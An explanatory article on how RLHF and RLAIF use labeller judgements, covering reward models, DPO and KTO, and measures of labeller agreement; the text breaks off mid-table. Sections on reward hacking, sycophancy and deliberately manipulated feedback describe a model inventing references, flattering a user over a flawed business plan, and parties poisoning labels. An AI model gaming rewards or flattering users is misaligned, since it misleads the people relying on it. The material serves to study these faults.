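# Labeller quality, manipulated feedback and learning from users in RLHF and RLAIF

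## How feedback from people, AI models and users trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A labeller is a person or AI model that follows instructions to judge answers for training. The labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. The developer uses many of these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the same procedure with an AI model as the labeller. Some developers also train on user signals, which are any user actions the developer treats as judgements, such as tapping a thumbs-up or a heart.

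The method exists because nobody can write a rule that defines a good answer. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists what such a rule would have to cover: accuracy, relevance, politeness, safety, the right length and honesty about doubt. People can still pick the better of two answers, which is often easier and more reliable than scoring a single answer.

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, only teaches it to continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with fragments of web text about executive orders, online gambling and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and gives the dates of Bush's two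 terms. In the September 2026 edition of the book, Lambert divides this further training into three parts. The model imitates sample answers, learns from preferences (RLHF and its relatives), and practises on tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the result. Preferences cover what no program can check, mostly style and tone, so the labels used in that part of the training can't be checked against a correct answer.

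### One comparison, from prompt to updated model

The best-known public template is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on sample answers to about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then compared the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model on those comparisons. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers instead.

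In an invented example, a labeller compares two answers to the prompt "Does boiling tap water remove lead?" Answer A says in two sentences that boiling leaves the lead behind and recommends a filter certified for lead. Answer B is longer and friendlier, and recommends ten minutes at a rolling boil. The labeller picks A, and the pipeline stores the prompt with A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one.

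The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. Suppose that it currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(a labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The difference is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will choose A 69% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. This loss is 0.37 if the recorded choice is A and 1.17 if it is B. The size of the weight update depends on the slope of the loss, which is 0.31 for a vote for A and 0.69 for a vote for B. A label that contradicts the reward model therefore has more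 than twice the effect here of one that agrees with it. This helps training correct the model's errors, but it also means that a false label has the most effect where the model was right.

The formula has limits that matter when auditing labels. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt does not change the predicted preferences (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*), so a score of 1.2 means little by itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the formula also assumes each answer has one score and preferences are transitive. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. The formula also does not distinguish between disagreement and indecision, so 69% may describe a crowd in which three people in ten firmly disagree or a single labeller who wavers.

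The number of comparisons in a dataset can also overstate how many separate judgements labellers made. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Shuffling these comparisons in with the rest as if they were independent made the reward model overfit, so the team processed each ranking as one batch.

The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting version, and a number called β sets the strength of that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at the optimum of this process, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so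 that the total is one. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the odds of A against B rise about fivefold with β at 0.5 and almost 3,000-fold with β at 0.1. Real training stops short of the optimum but moves in the same direction, so a preference that three labellers in ten do not share can become an answer that nearly every user receives.

A developer can do all this once, using comparisons already collected, or keep collecting new ones as the model changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the first approach offline RLHF and the second online RLHF.

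### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the same formula to express an answer's score in terms of the language model's probabilities. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when the scores of two answers to that prompt are subtracted. The scores therefore come from the language model itself rather than from a separate reward model. Training on each comparison raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Bista reports that carefully tuned PPO matched or beat DPO on harder tasks in later comparisons, so the simpler method has not made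 the reward model obsolete.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also works without pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled each answer as desirable or undesirable. Training raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones, relative to a baseline for how far the whole model has drifted from its starting point. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, where most people see only one answer. KTO also works with unbalanced data. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, it still outperformed DPO after the team discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

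In KTO, examples that conflict very strongly with the model's current probabilities have almost no effect on training. This filters out some mislabelled data, but also some correct examples that are hard to learn. When votes on the same answers contradict each other, KTO's default settings favour the majority. This can help when the minority is careless, but it is a risk when one party has manufactured the majority.

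### Paid labellers, AI labellers and users

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors had passed a screening test, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Because of cost, the researchers collected only one label for most comparisons. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, a figure not corrected for chance agreement.

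The instructions given to labellers affect how the finished model behaves. The InstructGPT team told labellers to reward humility about what one can know, and later suspected that this had taught the model to hedge, though the labellers may have done exactly as told. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

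An AI labeller works from a prompt. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic that Bista summarises, the developer writes a list of principles, and a model uses these principles to criticise answers and choose between them. The labels are cheap and plentiful, but they carry any bias in the judging model, and many labels from one model are not independent opinions.

Users give feedback without instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a chatbot reply would receive a heart. They turned to users because expert labellers following guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. But only about one message in a thousand received a heart, and the team counted every reply without one as a zero. Most labels in such a dataset therefore record only that a user didn't react, and that user may have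 been delighted, annoyed or busy.

| | Paid labellers | AI labellers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Written guidelines, often with training and a way to ask questions | A prompt or list of principles, identical every time | None |
| Identity checks | The vendor or developer can check who holds the contract; a skills test alone does not show who is at the keyboard | The developer knows which model is running, provided it logs the version | An account, and one person may hold several |
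| Judgements per item | Often one, because each costs money | As many as the developer will pay to compute, all sharing one model's errors | Usually none, seldom more than one |
| Motive | Pay, and keeping the contract | No stake in the result; training and prompt determine the verdict | Whatever the person wants from the conversation, or from the model |

### Reward hacking and sycophancy

A reward model approximates human judgement, and the language model is trained to score well on that approximation. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose labellers tend to prefer answers with references. The reward model then gives high scores to answers with references, and further training produces a language model that adds them to every answer. Some of these references are to articles that don't exist, so the answers get worse even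 as their scores rise.

When Han and colleagues put too much weight on predicted hearts, their model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often left a heart to close a chat warmly. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this kind of reward exploitation but doesn't prevent it. Bista cites experiments from 2023 in which continued training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered quality, as measured by a stronger reward model.

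Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or good for them. For example, a user shares a business plan and says she is proud of it, but she has added up the monthly costs wrong. The model calls the plan solid and doesn't mention the mistake, and she gives the response a thumbs-up.

Sycophancy can arise even when the reward model has no defect. If people like flattery, a reward model that predicts this preference is accurate, and labellers who all reward flattery will agree with one another. A related bias appeared at Meta, where the model that predicted heart reactions sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples and saw only a marginal improvement.

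### Four faults behind a bad label

If the stored record for the question about lead shows B, the answer that recommends boiling, nobody can tell why from that record alone.

The labeller may have read both answers carefully and made an honest mistake, believing B because boiling kills germs and it is natural to assume that it removes lead too. With better instructions, or ten minutes to look it up, the labeller would have chosen differently.

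Labellers can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose B were also right about lead, but longer and warmer than A. One labeller prefers A because they want only the fact, while another prefers B because they think a worried parent deserves more than two sentences. A developer who "corrects" one of them throws away information about what people want.

A labeller paid by the task may click without reading. Random clicks between two answers still pick the better one half the time, so they mostly shrink the gap between the answers' scores. If one label in five were random, the 69% in the worked example would fall to about 65%, and the gap would fall from 0.8 to about 0.63, with A still ahead. A lazy habit does more damage than random clicking. For example, a labeller who always picks the longer answer trains the reward model to treat length as quality.

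Some people manipulate feedback by recording B when they know that A is better, in order to change what the model learns. They could be a firm that sells kettles as water purifiers, or a group of users who find the result funny. They can pass the tests that catch careless labellers by labelling everything else correctly. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. They left adversarial examples in their training data and relied on a separate reward model for safety to counter them. This helps with unsafe answers but does little about false claims like the kettle firm's.

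Bista groups mistakes and disagreement together as label noise. This category is too broad for deciding how to handle a bad label, because the right responses conflict. Developers should respond to an honest error with clearer instructions or an expert, but keep both verdicts when labellers have different opinions. A labeller who clicks without reading should stop labelling. After manipulation, developers have to recheck everything else the same party has judged, including the labels that look correct.

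## Measuring how far labellers agree

A developer can't tell from a single label whether it is good, but can have a second labeller judge the same two answers without seeing the first verdict and check whether the two agree. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different labellers give the same judgement of the same item. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which is the number of items on which two labellers agree divided by the number both judged, expressed as a percentage.

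Suppose two labellers judge the same 100 comparisons. They both choose A on 45 comparisons and both choose B on 28. On 15 the first labeller chooses A and the second chooses B, and on the other 12 the reverse happens. They therefore agree 73% of the time. Two people flipping coins would agree about 50% of the time, so the labellers' agreement is only about 23 percentage points better than chance.

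### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance. In the example, the first labeller chose A 60 times and the second chose it 57 times. If both had kept those proportions but picked without reading, they would both have landed on A 0.60 × 0.57 = 34.2% of the time and both on B 0.40 × 0.43 = 17.2% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 51.4%, and so:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.73 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.44

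The labellers agreed 73.0% of the time, compared with the 51.4% expected by chance. That is 21.6 of the 48.6 percentage points possible above chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when labellers agree less often than they would by chance.

### Why rare labels pull kappa down

Now suppose the two labellers mark 100 answers as harmful or safe. Both mark 2 answers as harmful and 92 as safe. They disagree on the other 6, with each labeller marking 3 of them as harmful. Agreement is 94%. But each labeller used "safe" 95 times, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and kappa is only 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37. If each labeller had used both labels 50 times, the same number of disagreements would give a kappa of 0.88.

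The low figure partly reflects a real problem. When one labeller marks an answer as harmful, the other agrees only two times in five, and those are the answers a safety team most wants to catch. The figure is also very uncertain, because it depends on the eight answers that at least one labeller marked as harmful. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.77.

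Real datasets show the same effect. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, paid 46 contractors to grade documents found by search systems. The contractors judged that a document fully resolved the query only 11.8% of the time. Kappa on that question was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each label is, was 0.846 on the same answers. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI models use remembered preferences, reports a more extreme case, with 99.5% agreement on 200 judgements and a kappa of exactly 0. On another question both labellers gave the same answer all 400 times, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

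Replacing kappa with AC1 can hide disagreement about the rarer label. For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers given one of the labels, averaged across labellers. In the harmful-or-safe example, this gives 9.5% chance agreement and an AC1 of 0.93. An auditor who saw only that AC1 would not learn that the labellers agree on fewer than half of the harmful answers.

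Publishing the four counts is better because a reader can work out everything else from them, including how often labellers agree on each label separately (40% for "harmful" and 97% for "safe" here). If there are too many labels for a full table, the developer should give raw agreement, the share of each label and a confidence interval alongside kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) pairs raw agreement with kappa because nearly every answer to some safety questions is "no".

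### Ordered scales, larger groups and missing labels

Many developers ask labellers how much better one answer is than another. If one labeller says "much better" and another says "slightly better", ordinary kappa counts this as a complete disagreement, while weighted kappa counts it as a smaller error. With quadratic weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the number of steps between the two labels, so a gap of four steps counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total expected by chance.

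Weighting disagreements by their distance on the scale can hide whether labellers prefer the same answer, which is the information a reward model most needs. On a six-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", the two middle labels, "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better", are one step apart. "A is much better" and "A is better" are also one step apart, but only the first pair favours different answers. Developers should also report how often labellers pick the same answer. The weights make no sense for labels without an order. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, point this out about their own labels "below target" and "above target", which describe opposite failures.

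Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labellers. For each item it takes the share of labeller pairs that agree, averages this over all items, and corrects for chance using the overall share of each label. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing AI models that evaluate agents, three people judged 150 pairs and were unanimous on 77. In each of the 73 split votes, one of the three labeller pairs agreed, so average agreement is (77 + 73/3) / 150, or 67.6%. If the two options were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.35.

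The figure in *PADMÉ* is also 0.350, but it is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes alpha as practical because it works with any number of labellers, missing data, very unequal workloads, and both unordered and ordered labels. For two labellers and a two-way choice, alpha barely differs from kappa, and on the 100 comparisons above it is 0.45.

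The intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from the labellers. It can describe a single labeller's score or the average of several, and the two figures may differ widely. In the study by Schmidt and colleagues, the same contractors' grades had an alpha of 0.571 for a single grade and an ICC of 0.802 for the average of a panel. If one score has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the average of k scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.571 and three labellers, it gives 0.80. A developer who trains on single labels should not quote the reliability of an average.

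| Measure | Suits | Watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any design, as a companion figure | No allowance for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two labellers, unordered labels | Low or undefined when one label dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two labellers, ordered labels | Small penalty for opposite slight preferences |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more labellers, the same number of labels on every item | Treats ordered labels as unordered |
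| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of labellers, missing labels, any type of scale | Also low when one label dominates |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, single or averaged | Rises if the items vary more in quality |

Choosing between these measures isn't always straightforward. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of rated answers from NVIDIA, used weighted kappa because few of its roughly 1,000 labellers had judged the same items. Alpha would also have handled this, since it doesn't need any two labellers to share a set of items.

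### What agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement says something about accuracy only under assumptions. Suppose that each comparison has a correct answer, that two labellers are each right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this to 0.73 and solving gives a = (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 84%. A majority of three such labellers is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), which is about 93%. (The equation has a second solution, in which both labellers are right only 16% of the time. Agreement can't rule that out.)

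The assumption that labellers make independent errors is the weakest. Two people who both believe that boiling removes lead will agree on the wrong answer. Two people who always pick the longer answer will also agree when that answer is wrong, as will two accounts run by the same person.

Comparisons also differ in difficulty. Suppose everyone gets 46 of 100 comparisons right because they are obvious, and guesses on the other 54 because they are too close to call. Any two labellers would agree on about 73% of the comparisons. Each would be right on only about 73%, and so would a majority of three, because a majority of three guesses is right no more often than a single guess. Labellers may also differ in skill. A perfect labeller would agree 73% of the time with one who is right 73% of the time. And if a comparison is a matter of taste, it has no right answer, so accuracy can't be estimated.

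OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) allows a partial check. Its labellers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons. On the comparisons with enough shared labels, they also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three labellers raised this only to 77%. That is close to the 78% the formula predicts if the researchers were as fallible as the labellers. If the researchers were always right, the labellers' errors must have overlapped, because with independent errors they would have agreed with one another only 60% of the time. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

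### Agreement in published preference data

The most frequently quoted older figures measure different things. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and that another group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63%, but this is agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, so it can't be ranked with the InstructGPT figures. Anthropic chose those workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them on agreement.

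Researchers have since relabelled parts of the Anthropic data. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 720 comparisons to 33 annotators recruited through a graduate computer science course, and each comparison received two labels. The instructions were deliberately general. The annotators made the same choice 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. If a "no preference" from either annotator also counts as agreement, agreement rises to 81%. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.25, and its participants matched the original Anthropic label 59% of the time.

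NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.890 over 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five labellers. Before calculating kappa, the researchers kept only the three labels closest to one another for each comparison and dropped any comparison on which those three still differed by more than two points.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement for the preceding dataset at each stage of this filtering. The raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels for each comparison and removing comparisons with wide disagreement raised it to 0.843. Removing comparisons whose average preference rounded to zero raised it again, to 0.878. The people and their judgements were the same throughout. HelpSteer3-Preference included comparisons that rounded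 to zero when calculating agreement, so its 0.890 is best compared with 0.843.

Suppose five labellers each flip a coin to choose between A and B. At least three must make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar labels gives 100% agreement and a kappa of about 1. Most of NVIDIA's comparisons used a six-point scale and many had fewer than five labels, so the filter raises agreement by less there. Agreement calculated after filtering measures how consistent the remaining labels are, not how well labellers agree on the task.

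Agreement can also rise because labellers' judgements improve. For the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.465 at first and 0.706 after clarifying the guidelines, reviewing labels and removing labellers with low agreement. Final filtering raised it to 0.791. Along the way, the team and its vendor excluded about half of all labels. Clearer guidelines may have improved the judgements, but the published figures don't separate that effect from the effect of the removals.

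| Data | Labels per item | Agreement | Filtering before the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference: 40,476 comparisons of answers | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Closest three labels kept, wide disagreements dropped |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: 720 comparisons of answers | 2 | Weighted kappa 0.40 | None (0.64 without the most disputed items) |
| *PADMÉ*: 150 pairs | 3 | Alpha 0.350 | None (0.383 on filtered pairs) |
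| Schmidt and colleagues: 311 contests between lists of search results | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.421, raw agreement 72.1% | One labeller excluded |

Measured agreement also depends on how ties are treated. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of images. Pairs of labellers agreed 83.8% of the time when both chose an image rather than a tie. With ties included as a third label, Fleiss' kappa was 0.49.

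Agreement figures calculated by outside researchers also tend to be low. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for it and finds that labellers favoured different answers on about 39% of comparisons, after excluding cases where no labeller had a strong preference. A kappa or alpha between about 0.25 and 0.5 is therefore normal for human preferences that haven't been heavily filtered. A figure of 0.9 in fresh labels is a reason to check how they were processed before agreement was measured.

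### Designing the overlap sample

Developers must plan how to measure agreement before they collect labels. In PRISM, a public preference dataset, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people rated the same item and nobody can compare their verdicts, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes. Developers usually have a second labeller judge a share of the items, called an overlap sample. In the OpenAI summarisation project, 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. In an earlier OpenAI project, five people rated 5% of the summaries, according to *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023).

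The precision of an agreement estimate depends more on the number of items labelled twice than on their percentage of the dataset. In the 73% example, 100 shared comparisons give a kappa of 0.44 with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.62. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side takes about 320 comparisons, and narrowing it to 0.05 takes about 1,260. Each task or language reported separately needs roughly that many. Polish makes up 2.2% of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, or about 177 comparisons. With a 10% overlap, only 18 of these would be labelled twice, which is too few for a useful estimate of agreement in Polish. Small groups therefore need a larger share of their items labelled twice, up to all of them.

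Separate figures are still worth reporting because a pooled one can mislead. Suppose labellers know that one batch contains hostile prompts and another contains everyday ones. Without reading the prompts, each labeller marks a random 90% of the first batch as harmful and a random 10% of the second. Kappa is 0 within each batch. But if the batches are the same size, the pooled labels have 82% agreement against 50% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.64. The drug discovery study, in which five experts judged 30 answers on four qualities, shows a milder version of this. Granqvist and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three qualities, but 0.54 for all four pooled. NVIDIA's weighted kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual part and about 0.9 for the rest, but a different vendor supplied the multilingual labellers, so language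 may not be the cause of the difference.

The developer should randomly choose both the overlap items and the labellers assigned to them. Labellers should not know which items they share, or they may take more care with those. The developer should also shuffle the order of the two answers separately for each labeller. Otherwise a shared habit of choosing the second answer would count as agreement.

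Some teams collect extra labels only for difficult items. For HelpSteer2, two more people rated an answer if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Five labels make ten pairs and three labels make three, so an agreement score that pools all pairs gives disputed answers more than three times the weight of the others. Using only the first three labels avoids this.

A team may also deliberately oversample rare cases. For *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, two annotators cross-checked 270 answers, about 6% of the total, and made sure that at least a third were "misaligned". This gives a more stable estimate of agreement on the rare label. But the weighted kappa of 0.801 describes only this sample, so the developer would have to reweight the items to estimate agreement on the full set.

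Comparisons that share a prompt are not independent, and confidence intervals need to account for this. A developer can resample whole prompts instead of single comparisons, recalculate kappa each time and take the range that contains 95% of the results. Schmidt and colleagues likewise treated all contests about one search query as a single cluster.

Agreement can also fall over time even if labellers are as careful as before, because a model's answers may become harder to tell apart as it improves. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. To distinguish harder comparisons from a change in the labellers, the developer can mix a fixed set of old comparisons into each month's work. The developer should not discuss those items with labellers, because coaching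 would raise agreement on them without improving anything else.

An agreement target can have a similar effect. For *BeaverTails*, a dataset of safety labels, the team inspected batches from its labelling vendor and accepted those with at least 90% agreement. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Better criteria explain some of the rise, since changing the definition of harm had raised agreement by about 15%. Labellers may also have learned to predict the inspectors' judgements.

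### Where the cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.8 come from

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the common rule that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. Such rules usually come from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". They presented these divisions as arbitrary benchmarks for discussing an example. For research that codes texts, Klaus Krippendorff asked for an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

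Researchers differ in how they describe agreement scores. *MedTutor* (2026), a study of AI-written teaching material for radiologists, calls an alpha of 0.493 "fair", while Wang and colleagues call a weighted kappa of 0.489 "moderate".

For a choice between two equally common options, under the assumptions used earlier, a kappa of 0.6 means that labellers agree 80% of the time and are each right about 89% of the time. A kappa of 0.8 means 90% agreement and 95% accuracy. Few people reach that level when comparing two decent answers. In the summarisation project, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, rising to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. A developer who sets a cut-off of 0.8 will probably meet it by discarding difficult items.

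Researchers disagree about whether discarding low-agreement labels helps. The HelpSteer2 team considers high agreement crucial for training and filtered its data for it. But in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, most attempts to filter made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the rest, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

A pilot is a better source for an agreement cut-off than a textbook. In *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video generation project, annotators rated pairs in batches of 200 and discussed their disagreements after each batch until agreement stopped changing. The stable level shows how much agreement the task and instructions allow, and a later fall below it is a reason to investigate. For a rare label such as "harmful", the developer should set the cut-off for agreement on that label alone.

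## Working out why labellers disagree

Labellers can disagree because an instruction is vague, because a batch contains many close calls, or because they have firm but different tastes. A low agreement score, such as a kappa of 0.3, doesn't distinguish these causes, so it doesn't show what to fix. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from signal, which is disagreement rooted in labellers' beliefs and experiences. Developers should fix the causes of noise and record the disagreement that counts as signal.

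When labellers disagree, it makes sense to start with the causes that the developer controls and suspect the labellers last. Otherwise a labeller who misread an instruction can be mistaken for one who has unusual values or isn't reading at all. Causes can also combine, so a single disputed item may need several tests. For example, *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that an ambiguous text may divide labellers according to their personal or group identity.

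| Possible cause, in the order to check | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Give the same items to two random groups, one with the current instructions and one with a rewrite | Adopt the rewrite if it raises agreement, then relabel |
| Hard or ambiguous items | Give disputed items to new labellers with more time, sources or the missing context | Expert labels, a clearer prompt, or permission to call a tie |
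| Different readings of a word such as "helpful" | Ask for separate scores for accuracy, completeness and tone, and interview labellers who disagree | Define the word, or use the separate scores |
| Different values | Check that labellers stick to their choices when the item returns, the wording changes or a related item comes up | Keep the split |
| No settled opinion | Repeat and reword the item, and offer a "no preference" option | Drop the item, or ask only whether the answer is acceptable |
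| Carelessness | Check obvious items and answer times | Review the labeller's other work |

The two groups testing the instructions need to work at the same time, because agreement can also rise with practice. In a before-and-after comparison, that improvement would look like an effect of the rewritten instructions.

Labellers may disagree because they interpret a word differently, which is easy to miss because each can apply their own interpretation consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If labellers agree that answer A is more accurate and answer B is kinder, but split over which is more helpful, they probably interpret "helpful" differently. Defining the word will raise agreement, but labellers may follow the definition even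 if they think it's wrong. The developer therefore has to decide whether it wants labellers to give their own opinions or apply a policy.

*Diverging Preferences* gives an idea of the causes a developer is likely to find. The researchers read disputed comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and noted the likely causes of each dispute, often more than one. The most common was a difference in length between the answers, which they noted in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. In one case, the prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Prompts with more than one valid interpretation played a part in 20% of disputes in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24% respectively. Identifying these causes also takes judgement, and when three of the researchers coded the same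 comparisons, their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

### Repeating and rewording the question

In a test-retest check, a labeller judges the same item again without knowing that it is a repeat. In a framing check, the labeller judges a reworded item with the same meaning. For example, "Is this response helpful?" could be reworded as "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Adding "and completely" to only one version would change its meaning by introducing another criterion.

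Test-retest results are most useful alongside agreement between labellers. Suppose that each labeller has some probability of choosing A on a given comparison, and that this probability varies from person to person. If repeated judgements are independent, then on average:

self-agreement − agreement between labellers = 2 × variance of that probability across labellers

If two labellers agree 73% of the time and each repeats their own choice 75% of the time when shown the same item again, most of the disagreement comes from labellers being inconsistent with themselves. If they agree equally often but each repeats their own choice 95% of the time, most of it comes from lasting differences between them. Those differences need not be in values, since someone who always picks the longer answer is also consistent. Self-agreement can also be inflated if a labeller remembers an item and copies their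 earlier choice.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, preferably in another session and after at least 20 other items. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller, but that gives only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. If a labeller makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for their consistency is about 58% to 92%.

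### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels record no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant.

To look for similar behaviour in preference data, the team compared the scores each person gave to similar items. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. To measure similarity, they used a language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. The cut-off for similarity was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent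 if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both percentages are imperfect measures of inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts, so some people may have been reacting to real differences between answers. In an appendix, 24,138 of 43,933 PRISM pairs (55%) are inconsistent at the same cut-off, which is hard to reconcile with 20%.

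The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which the team judged equivalent. In one of the other pairs, one prompt was about how a school records grades and the other was about what personal details it keeps. The researchers expected people to rate the second as more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected. The equivalent pairs are better evidence, and on those, 16.7% of observations differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

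The PRISM team also examined 44 cases in which one person had given different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these cases by hand into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
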